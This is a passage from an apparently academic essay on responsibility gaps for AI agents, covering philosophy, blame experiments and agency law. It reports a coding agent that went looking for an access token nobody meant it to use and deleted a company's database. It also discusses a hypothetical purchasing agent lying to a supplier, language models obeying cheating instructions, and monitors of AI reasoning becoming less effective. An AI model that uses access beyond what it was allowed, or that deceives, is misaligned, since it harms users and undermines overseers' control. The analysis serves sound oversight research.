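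One of Champagne's two objections to Königs, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, is that a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, like a calamity, so nobody can accept that gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. This part of their disagreement is about the meaning of "gap". Königs had anticipated the objection in a footnote, where he remarks that if the word means a problematic absence of responsibility, then his claim is simply that there are no gaps.

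Champagne's other objection is stronger. To call a maker negligent, we need a link between what the maker did and what the machine did, and a truly autonomous robot would break that link by deciding for itself. Even a well-intentioned company would have no say in the robot's actions, so if the robot murdered people, it would make no difference who had built it.

This argument, however, concerns machines that do not exist. Champagne says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions, and that only strict, "free-will-like" autonomy creates gaps. Current agents lack that autonomy, since their behaviour depends heavily on how developers trained them and what users asked for. Champagne also recommends not releasing truly autonomous robots, or demanding answers from whoever does. People would then have to answer for the release itself, which is close to Königs's view.

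Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reached a related conclusion in 2023, arguing that there are no responsibility gaps and that the real problem is a lack of control, because people may build machines that are riskier than anyone should accept. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and splits it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Focusing on control suits oversight better than looking for a culprit. Before the purchasing agent starts, its deployer can ask who would notice a false quote and who could stop the next one.

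Some harms still occur when everyone has taken reasonable care, and Königs's relaxed attitude to these is fairly convincing. If an operator loses a rover because of a sandstorm and the radio delay, Matthias himself says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. Königs adds that it may be fair to make blameless people pay for damage they caused, and employers already pay for some of their employees' wrongs through vicarious liability. A victim can therefore be compensated even if nobody deserves blame.

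Königs is less convincing about incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately avoid blame will make less effort to prevent harm. Königs answers that people can still be blamed for carelessness, so they still have a reason to take care. But nobody can blame them until the carelessness is discovered, and in the purchasing-agent case the evidence is in a log that the supplier cannot read.

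### Many hands

The engineer in Königs's example designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone. Königs set up the case this way to avoid the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. One person rarely designs, builds and operates an AI agent alone, and the PocketOS deletion depended on choices at more than one company.

This problem is older than AI. Da Silva repeats an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit about a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found that the ferry company had been extremely sloppy. But the courts could not identify any individual seriously enough at fault, and imposed no penalty that matched the disaster.

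Groups can also produce results that no member wanted. In another of Pettit's examples, a committee of three votes separately on three points and will cut pay to fund safety measures if all three pass. If each member rejects a different point, all three members oppose the pay cut, but every point passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead.

Something similar could happen among sub-agents. One might estimate a rival's price, another might store that estimate in a table headed "rival quotes", and a third might cite the table in an email to the supplier. The supplier would receive a false quote, although none of the three had set out to invent one.

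*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that AI adds no new kind of responsibility gap. Either the gap reduces to the problem of many hands, or we have to accept that collectives can be responsible in their own right. This fits PocketOS well, and it suggests that familiar remedies, such as giving each part of a system a named owner, would help. But AI does change who can answer for mistakes. If a ferry company's staff each make a small mistake, an investigator can ask every one of them why. Sub-agents cannot answer for themselves, so someone else has to answer for their part.

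### Too many people to ask

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Responsibility includes more than blame and punishment, and Da Silva reports that Tigard suggests other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that responsibility is abundant, because many people are usually responsible for harm that an AI system causes.

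Kiener's argument starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, and they have a right to ask for it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen the particular accident.

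Applied to AI, this makes many people answerable. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the weaker grip combine. Carol and Dan must each answer for the crash, and neither can avoid this by blaming the other. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. But if Carol had only designed a backup system that never came into play, she would not have to answer for the crash, because she would not have helped cause it.

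Strict answerability is a weaker notion than blame, but Matthias's own definition of responsibility makes it harder to object that Kiener has changed the subject. Matthias writes that a responsible person either should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment and praise. Kiener rejects the premise that responsibility requires control and foresight, but only for the part of responsibility that consists in giving explanations, so the culpability gap may remain.

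In the purchasing-agent case, the supplier could ask the manufacturer, the maker of the agent product and perhaps the model developer to explain themselves. In practice, however, each may know only part of what happened, and each may send the supplier to the others. Kiener allows that some people have a stronger duty to answer than others and that it may be right to approach them first. The manufacturer seems the obvious one to approach first, since it ran the agent and has the log.

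A person might also choose to accept responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens argue that someone can agree in advance to take the blame for a robot's acts, and Kiener has argued that people can do so afterwards, according to Champagne. An advance commitment is much more useful to the supplier, because a company that has seen the damage has a strong reason to stay silent.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

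Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a mathematical result. They model people and AI agents as members of a network who influence one another, and they divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They impose four axioms on any legitimate division:

- Attributability: members get a share only if their actions affected the outcome.
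- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability with which that member could predict the outcome.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns loops that contain both people and AI agents, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic system that then changes its advice. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies the fraction of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score in the smallest such loop, and *n* the number of people and agents in that loop. The proof then goes like this:

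1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so Attributability excludes everyone else.
2. No member can predict those outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*, because every prediction depends on an AI agent whose beliefs are partly hidden.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share exceeds 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of one, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

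Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. The threshold for *a* is 0.5 in a loop of two members, about 0.67 in a loop of three and 0.9 in a loop of ten. In the paper's trading firm example, the smallest loop has three members and *a* is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 1.137 and a legitimate division exists. If *a* rises to 0.7, the shares total at most 0.9, and no one can bear the remaining tenth. In a hospital example, *a* is 0.175, far below the threshold. The paper also checks the result on 3,000 randomly generated networks, but notes that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

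The Foreseeability Bound is hard to accept. If someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and shoots a stranger dead, the axiom limits the shooter's responsibility to one sixth, because they could predict the death with a probability of only one in six. Nobody else took part, so five sixths of the responsibility belongs to no one. This case involves no AI and no loop, and most people would hold the shooter fully responsible. The axiom treats the probability of a harm as if it measured blame for causing it. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least one.

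The limit on prediction in step 2 is also doubtful, for the same reason as Matthias's footnote. Someone can predict a common outcome without knowing anything about an agent's hidden beliefs. For example, the manufacturer can expect a false quote somewhere in 3,000 emails without that knowledge.

Completeness requires the shares of responsibility for a harm to add up to one, an assumption Kiener rejects. If Carol and Dan can each be fully responsible for the same crash, their shares can total more than one. The paper cites joint and several liability in support of the axiom, but that rule lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers, which is hard to reconcile with fixed shares.

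The model also assigns shares of responsibility to machines. In the hospital example, the loop consists of two AI systems and one doctor, whose share cannot exceed 82.5 per cent. If only people can answer for harm, as both Matthias and the defenders of the tool view believe, then nobody answers for at least 17.5 per cent of the responsibility in a case that passes the paper's test.

The axioms fit real organisations poorly in two further ways. First, the network is fixed in the model, so the decision to build the system and switch it on receives no share of responsibility, even though the fault often lies there. Second, companies routinely make one person answer for a department regardless of what that person could have foreseen, and the law treats the company itself as a single defendant. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole.

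The attention to loops is still useful. If people review an agent's output and the agent does not adapt to their reactions before the decision takes effect, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agent is. The theorem also doesn't show that transparency is futile. According to the paper, transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy, but transparency lowers the autonomy score by letting supervisors see what the agent believes.

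### How each side can use the gap

The argument for a responsibility gap works only if the machine is independent enough to excuse the people behind it but cannot be held responsible itself. Defenders of the tool view agree that the machine cannot be held responsible but deny that it excuses anyone. Königs's example of the engineer supports them, because we can see what she did wrong without calling her vehicle an agent. In *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, Giubilini makes the related suggestion that talk of responsibility gaps in medicine reveals duties that doctors had before they used AI.

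Critics can reply that treating the system as a tool also leaves harms that nobody answers for. If the system was only a tool and everyone took reasonable care, the natural conclusion is that the supplier suffered an accident. A company that regards the lie as an accident has little reason to find out how it happened or to tell the supplier. The critics would rather record the lie as the agent's choice and then ask who should have prevented it.

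Rules such as AB 316 stop defendants from using the gap as an excuse, but whether such rules can close it depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to this question. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew. On the other, our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible, provided our reactions are fitting. On the first view, a legislature can decide who pays but not who deserves blame. On the second, a rule that people come to accept as fair could eventually close the gap, and experiments on whom people blame are relevant evidence.

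Defenders of the tool view could use Kiener's example of the lorry driver to answer the critics' complaint. A lorry is a tool, yet its driver owes the parents an explanation even when he has done nothing wrong. If the manufacturer accepts the same duty, it has to examine the log and tell the supplier what it finds, whether or not anyone was careless. But if an agent had no identifiable owner, the supplier would have nobody to ask.

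## How the tool view affects day-to-day supervision

Supervisors have to decide what to check before anyone knows whether something will go wrong. Calling an AI system a tool might affect that decision by changing whom people expect to be held responsible for the result, or which failures they look for. Experiments offer some evidence about how wording affects blame, but only indirect evidence about what supervisors look for.

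### How wording moves blame

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning program, for $432,500. Christie's told the press that an algorithm had made it. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose code Obvious seems to have reused.

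*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this sale. About 320 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a story about an AI artwork. The story described the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as a humanlike artist that acted independently. The artwork either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and brought a fine. Participants rated how responsible each party was and divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

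People who read the agent version held the artist less responsible, and held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. They divided the money in the same pattern. In both versions, participants still considered the artist the most responsible of the humans.

This only partly supports the defenders of the tool view. They expect talk of agents to draw attention away from people, but it drew attention away from the person who used the system and towards the person who built it. Calling a system a tool therefore seems to keep responsibility on its users and slightly reduce its makers' share. Companies benefit in the same way when they excuse themselves by saying their product is a neutral tool.

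However, the agent version of the story gave the AI more independence as well as a more human description, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered. If a system really does more of the work by itself, giving its user less credit may be sensible.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 participants, repeated in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged how much credit or blame a person deserves for text that a language model helped to produce, but the experiment did not compare the words "tool" and "agent". Fine-tuning the model on the person's own earlier writing generally increased the credit for good results but made no significant difference to the blame for harmful ones, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned more blame to people who had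 used a model than to people who had not.

### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the user is not always fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human protects the technology by absorbing the blame. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who shouts at the employee beside an airline's check-in kiosk because the airline has cancelled a flight.

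A company can create a moral crumple zone by assigning one person more supervision than anyone could do. Suppose a manufacturer runs 20 AI purchasing agents, and each sends 3,000 emails over three weeks. Together they send 4,000 every working day. If one clerk has to approve them all, spending 30 seconds on each would take more than 33 hours a day, so the clerk will approve most of them unread. When a supplier complains about a false quote, the manufacturer can blame the clerk for approving it.

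The tool view makes it easier to scapegoat the clerk if "whoever used the tool" comes to mean "whoever clicked". The phrase can also include the managers who gave the clerk 20 agents, since they were using the agents too and had far more say over how the agents worked. To avoid scapegoating the clerk, a company can ask, before the agents start, what each named supervisor can see, how long they have to look at it and what they can stop. If the answers are poor, the company should give responsibility for the emails to someone who can change the arrangement.

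### Dishonest instructions and obedient machines

Supervisors also have to think about the people who give agents their instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. Most used a die-roll task, in which participants see ten rolls of a die and report the results. They earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they can earn more by lying.

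In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the program. In a second study of 801 people, about half of those who could choose whether to delegate did so, and the results were very similar.

| How the participant gave instructions | What this involved | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
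| No delegation | Reporting the rolls in person | 95% |
| Rules | Stating which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Choosing one of three sets of data to train the program | About 50% |
| A goal | Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest cheating makes people feel. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details of the lie to the program and avoid thinking of themselves as dishonest.

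The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting without meaning to cheat. The result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, but the middle settings still counted as partial cheating. The drop from 95 to 75 per cent is harder to dismiss, because participants who wrote rules had to spell out every false report.

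These experiments varied how much the person had to specify, not whether the AI was called a "tool" or an "agent". That is much of the practical difference between a program that follows steps and an agent that pursues a goal. The results raise a problem for Ferguson's suggestion that audit trails reveal who instructed an AI system to do harm. More people cheated in the goal condition, yet a log from it would contain a preference for profit, while a log from the rules condition would contain an order to lie. A supervisor who reads the employee's instruction to the purchasing agent should therefore look for pressure as well as improper orders, because an instruction such as "Cut the cost of parts by 20 per cent or we lose the contract" gives an agent a reason to lie without mentioning lying.

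In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human and for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. The researchers then paid 975 other people to carry out the instructions. They also ran a version of the experiment in which participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents followed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the language models followed about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

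Those figures come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often current models would obey. They do show what a company might lose by replacing staff with agents. A purchasing clerk who refuses to invent a quote acts as a safeguard, though the company may never have documented this. If the company gives the clerk's work to an agent, it needs to check whether anything else now provides that safeguard.

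Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did little to restrain the three newer models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a ban on mentioning a rival's price without a written quote. But the ban would have to reach every sub-agent, and the manufacturer's main agent writes the sub-agents' briefs.

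Delegating to machines can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human, so the effect of machines on behavior seems to depend heavily on the task.

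None of this is strong evidence about professional overseers. The people who read about the AI artist judged a finished story and did not have to look for faults. The people who rolled dice risked a few cents and had no job to lose. A security engineer has training, logs and a duty to look, which might make the choice of word irrelevant. But an engineer who has read uneventful logs for six months may pay less attention than a newcomer, whatever the company calls the system. Researchers could test whether the word matters by giving two groups of security staff the same agent logs with planted violations, calling the system a tool in one group and an agent in the other, and counting how many violations each group catches.

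### What PocketOS's credentials allowed

Without such an experiment, we can still ask which checks each picture recommends. Someone supervising a tool looks for defects and makes sure that people use it correctly. Someone supervising an agent does this too, but also asks what the agent could do with its access if its instructions failed. For the purchasing agent, the difference looks like this:

| When | Checks for a tool | Further checks for an agent |
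|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Does it compare prices correctly, and does the employee know how to use it? | Which accounts and passwords can it reach, and what is the worst it could do with each? |
| During the task | Are the orders accurate? | Is it doing anything outside the task, and who can stop it? |
| Afterwards | Did a bug or a user's mistake cause the problem? | Which sub-agent acted, on whose brief, and could any agent have altered the record? |

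The deletion of PocketOS's database illustrates why the further checks matter. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, described it first-hand in a post on X on 25 April 2026. According to Notebookcheck, the agent was Cursor, a coding product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it went looking for a token instead of stopping to ask what to do. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion caused 30 hours of chaos at the company, whose customers are mainly car rental firms, and that PocketOS has since recovered its data.

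Checks for defects and correct use might well have found nothing wrong beforehand. Crane was using a coding agent for coding, and in a test environment, as a careful user would. It would have been more useful to ask what the agent could do with its access. That would have meant searching the files it could reach for tokens and finding out what each token permitted, regardless of the company's written rules.

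A defender of the tool view can object, mostly correctly, that this is ordinary computer security. A badly written script with the same token could also have deleted the database, and nobody needs to call a script an agent to limit its permissions. But this agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use, whereas an ordinary script uses the credentials a programmer gave it. An agent's supervisor therefore has to consider everything the agent could find, which is much more than what it was given.

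The case also complicates the argument against the tool view. PocketOS relied on telling the agent what not to do, as a manager would with a trusted colleague. One could argue that PocketOS would have been safer if it had thought of the agent as a dangerous machine and limited what it could do, as a guard does on a saw.

I put less weight on whether we call a system a "tool" or an "agent" than on whether a safeguard still works when the system ignores it.

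Unlike a written rule, a cloud provider's requirement that a person confirm any deletion of live data passes that test, because the agent cannot confirm on the person's behalf.

### Insiders and codes of conduct

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposes a similar test in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He recommends that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks, the term security staff use for people who could do damage with their legitimate access. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and he does not assume that the models are malicious.

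Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to be outside the model. He traces this to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter, and no model should be the only judge of its own work. He accepts that models can usefully check one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

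A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

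An agent that followed this code would have stopped at PocketOS's login problem and asked for help. But the code works only if training makes models follow it, and Microsoft has not yet trained a model on the draft. Nadella's controls cover cases where training fails. The two documents complement each other, and neither requires deciding whether a model is really a tool. The code puts people in charge, as defenders of the tool view want, but also allows for a system that might find a way around its instructions.

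The comparison with employees has limits. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a bank doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account, because being able to do something is different from having the authority to do it. This distinction applies readily to agents. But a bank also relies on the analyst's conscience and fear of losing the job. An agent has no job to lose, and the models that Köbis and colleagues tested refused dishonest orders less often than people did. Companies that apply staff controls to agents may therefore need to make them stricter.

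### When monitoring gets harder

Limits on access cannot prevent every harm. An access token with narrower permissions would have saved PocketOS's database, but the purchasing sub-agent lied in an email it had permission to send. Even a filter that held back every undocumented price claim would miss a hint such as "others have been more generous". A person or another system therefore has to understand what the agent is doing.

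Companies often give day-to-day supervision of an agent to a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Nadella calls visible reasoning non-negotiable but concedes that companies can't depend on it alone, and the institute's findings support that concession.

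Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability. Even on the tool view, someone who wants to trace a harm back to human choices needs evidence of what the system did and why. If that evidence gets worse, insisting that people are responsible will not show which people are.

### Supervising an agent while answering for a tool

A company can accept full responsibility for an AI system and still supervise it as something that may act against instructions. Nadella takes roughly this position, writing that companies "can't outsource responsibility" for what AI does on their behalf and that a model provider's assurances do not relieve them of it. He also tells them to assume the model is compromised. These views are consistent because a company's responsibility depends on what its people could have done, even though it has to choose safeguards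 based on what the system might do.

Microsoft has an interest in this position because it sells AI to the companies that Nadella wants to take responsibility. His argument gives those companies a good reason to control their agents' access, but it doesn't excuse a provider that sells them a defective model.

Supervising a system as an agent can make it harder for a company to escape responsibility for what the system does. Suppose a manufacturer's security plan lists "agent invents a competing offer" as a risk and requires a document to back every price claim. If a manager switches that requirement off to save time and the agent then invents an offer, the manufacturer can hardly tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. A less scrupulous company might therefore avoid writing such a plan.

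## What agency law says about delegated actors

Businesses acted through other people long before they acted through software, and they could rarely watch those people all day. Common-law courts therefore developed rules, known as agency law, for deciding when an employee's or a broker's act should count as the business's own. These rules offer a useful comparison for the purchasing-agent case because courts already apply them when a human buyer lies to a supplier.

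### How agency works between people

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the definition of agency that American courts usually start from. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and its restatements summarise case law but are not law themselves. Under the definition, agency arises when the principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it and the agent agrees. If the manufacturer hires a buyer called Ruth and tells her to cut the cost of parts, she becomes its agent when she accepts.

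Ruth's deals bind the manufacturer if she has authority to make them. She has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the manufacturer has said or done, that it wants her to act as she does. She has to use judgment, because instructions never cover everything. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's commentary that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

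Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see the agent's instructions. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief traces back to something the principal did. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), gives one example in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had told its agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised the singers payment regardless of revenue. The court held the company to his promise because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on his authority.

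In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), the railway company CSX sold old railcars to a man who wrote from a Recovery Express email address. His cheque for about $115,000 bounced. Recovery Express had given him the address, but the court held that an email address alone doesn't show that someone has authority to buy railcars for a company. The court said that otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the president's contracts.

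A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, by saying so or by behaving in a way that implies acceptance. The principal must know the important facts, and it can't keep the good parts of a deal while rejecting the rest. If Ruth invents a rival's quote and the manufacturer keeps the low price after learning how she got it, it may have ratified her lie.

In return for this power, Ruth owes the manufacturer duties. She must be loyal, so she may not take secret benefits from suppliers, act for the other side in a deal, compete with the manufacturer or use its confidential information for herself. She must take the care that buyers normally take, and more if she has special skills. She must stay within her authority and obey lawful instructions. If she appoints a subagent with permission, she is responsible to the manufacturer for what the subagent does.

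Vicarious liability is the rule that matters most to the supplier. An employer has to pay for torts, meaning civil wrongs, that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer took every care. The scope covers work that the employer assigned and other conduct under its control. It excludes what lawyers call a frolic, an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ruth's lie falls within the scope because she told it while doing her job and to save her employer money. The supplier could also sue Ruth, since agents remain liable for their own torts.

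If the manufacturer had hired an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the work, it would usually not be vicariously liable. It could still be liable for its own negligence, including, as Kolt points out, negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent.

### Why software cannot be a legal agent

Both parties to an agency relationship must be persons, which in law includes companies and governments. DeMott explains that a computer program does not qualify because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The common law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

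The Restatement's commentary reached the same conclusion, but only "at present". Kolt notes that the commentary cited a single article in support and left out earlier scholarship on the other side. Drawing on Samir Chopra and Laurence White, he describes how the two camps might be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful just as systems gain that autonomy. When an agent goes beyond its actual and apparent authority, the principal is not liable and the agent has to answer for the excess, which an AI system has no means to do.

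Chesterman's objection is hard to answer while AI systems own nothing. If a court treated the purchasing agent as a legal agent and changed nothing else, the manufacturer would gain a new defence, but the supplier would have no additional party to sue.

### Contracts that software makes

The term "electronic agent" nevertheless appears in American law, in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. DeMott reports that the act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. The official commentary calls it a machine and a tool of the person who uses it.

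The act binds people to their software's contracts in three steps. First, the parties must have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behaviour. Second, a message counts as a person's own act if that person's software sent it. Third, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human or another electronic agent, even if nobody on the software's side knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise stops people from escaping a contract merely because software made it, if the software's action is legally attributable to them.

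UETA lets an individual cancel a transaction after making a mistake, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, if the other side's program gave them no chance to correct it. A company whose own program made the mistake has no similar right under UETA and has to rely on ordinary contract law, which may release it from the contract if the other side knew or should have known about the error.

These rules can be harsher on users than agency law. Suppose US law governed the case of Sebastian Heyneman, whose AI agent committed him to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos. If a human assistant had agreed to the payment, Heyneman could have replied that he had authorised only a search for a speaking slot. The organisers would then have had to show that he himself had done something to make the assistant look authorised. But if the assistant is a tool, its email is treated as his own, and he can't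 claim that it exceeded its authority. He could still argue that no reasonable businessman would have taken the email as a firm promise, but that defence is much narrower.

### What courts have decided

Courts have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger named Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly replied that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

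The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision does not establish that a careful company would also have to pay, and it does not bind other courts because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's applicant-screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. US employment discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and recommending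 others. The judge contrasted Workday's software with simpler tools, such as a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's own filter.

The alleged agent in *Mobley* is the company that sells the software, not the software itself. This makes the ruling useful to people who hold the tool view but do not want vendors to shift all liability to their customers. The ruling is limited, however, because the judge was interpreting discrimination statutes, had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the judge let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, again without deciding whether the software discriminates.

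A Munich court went further and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates the ruling to 28 May 2026. German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages as an indirect participant, which becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that an overview combines its sources into new claims that appear on none of the cited pages, and that these claims were Google's own because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

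The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's response that the overviews "reflect" information already on the web. Google also argued that users should check the results themselves, but the court rejected this because each overview read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning. According to the trade magazine Security Management, the court also denied the overviews free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. The court therefore treated the text as Google's for liability, but not as anyone's opinion for free-speech protection.

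The ruling is only an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal. Vetrugno still sees a pattern, because courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different German laws. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in an appeal from the Hamm case. None of these courts needed agency law to hold a company responsible for what its software wrote. But the cases are about false or unfair statements, and an order to stop repeating a false statement doesn't compensate anyone for money already lost.

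### Agency law as a guide for designers

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to list what can go wrong when one party acts for another, but does not propose that courts apply agency law directly to AI systems. The agent knows things that the principal doesn't, has to interpret vague instructions, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass work to others. All four problems arise with the purchasing agent. Kolt argues that the usual remedies might fail. An employer can offer Ruth a bonus, read her emails or sue her. But a bonus may not change how software pursues its goal, the software may work too fast for anyone to follow, and a court can't fine it.

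For liability, Kolt would ask which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. The rule on negligent selection, training and supervision could be a model for the duties of developers and deployers. Kolt doubts that the rule's usual limit to foreseeable harm suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

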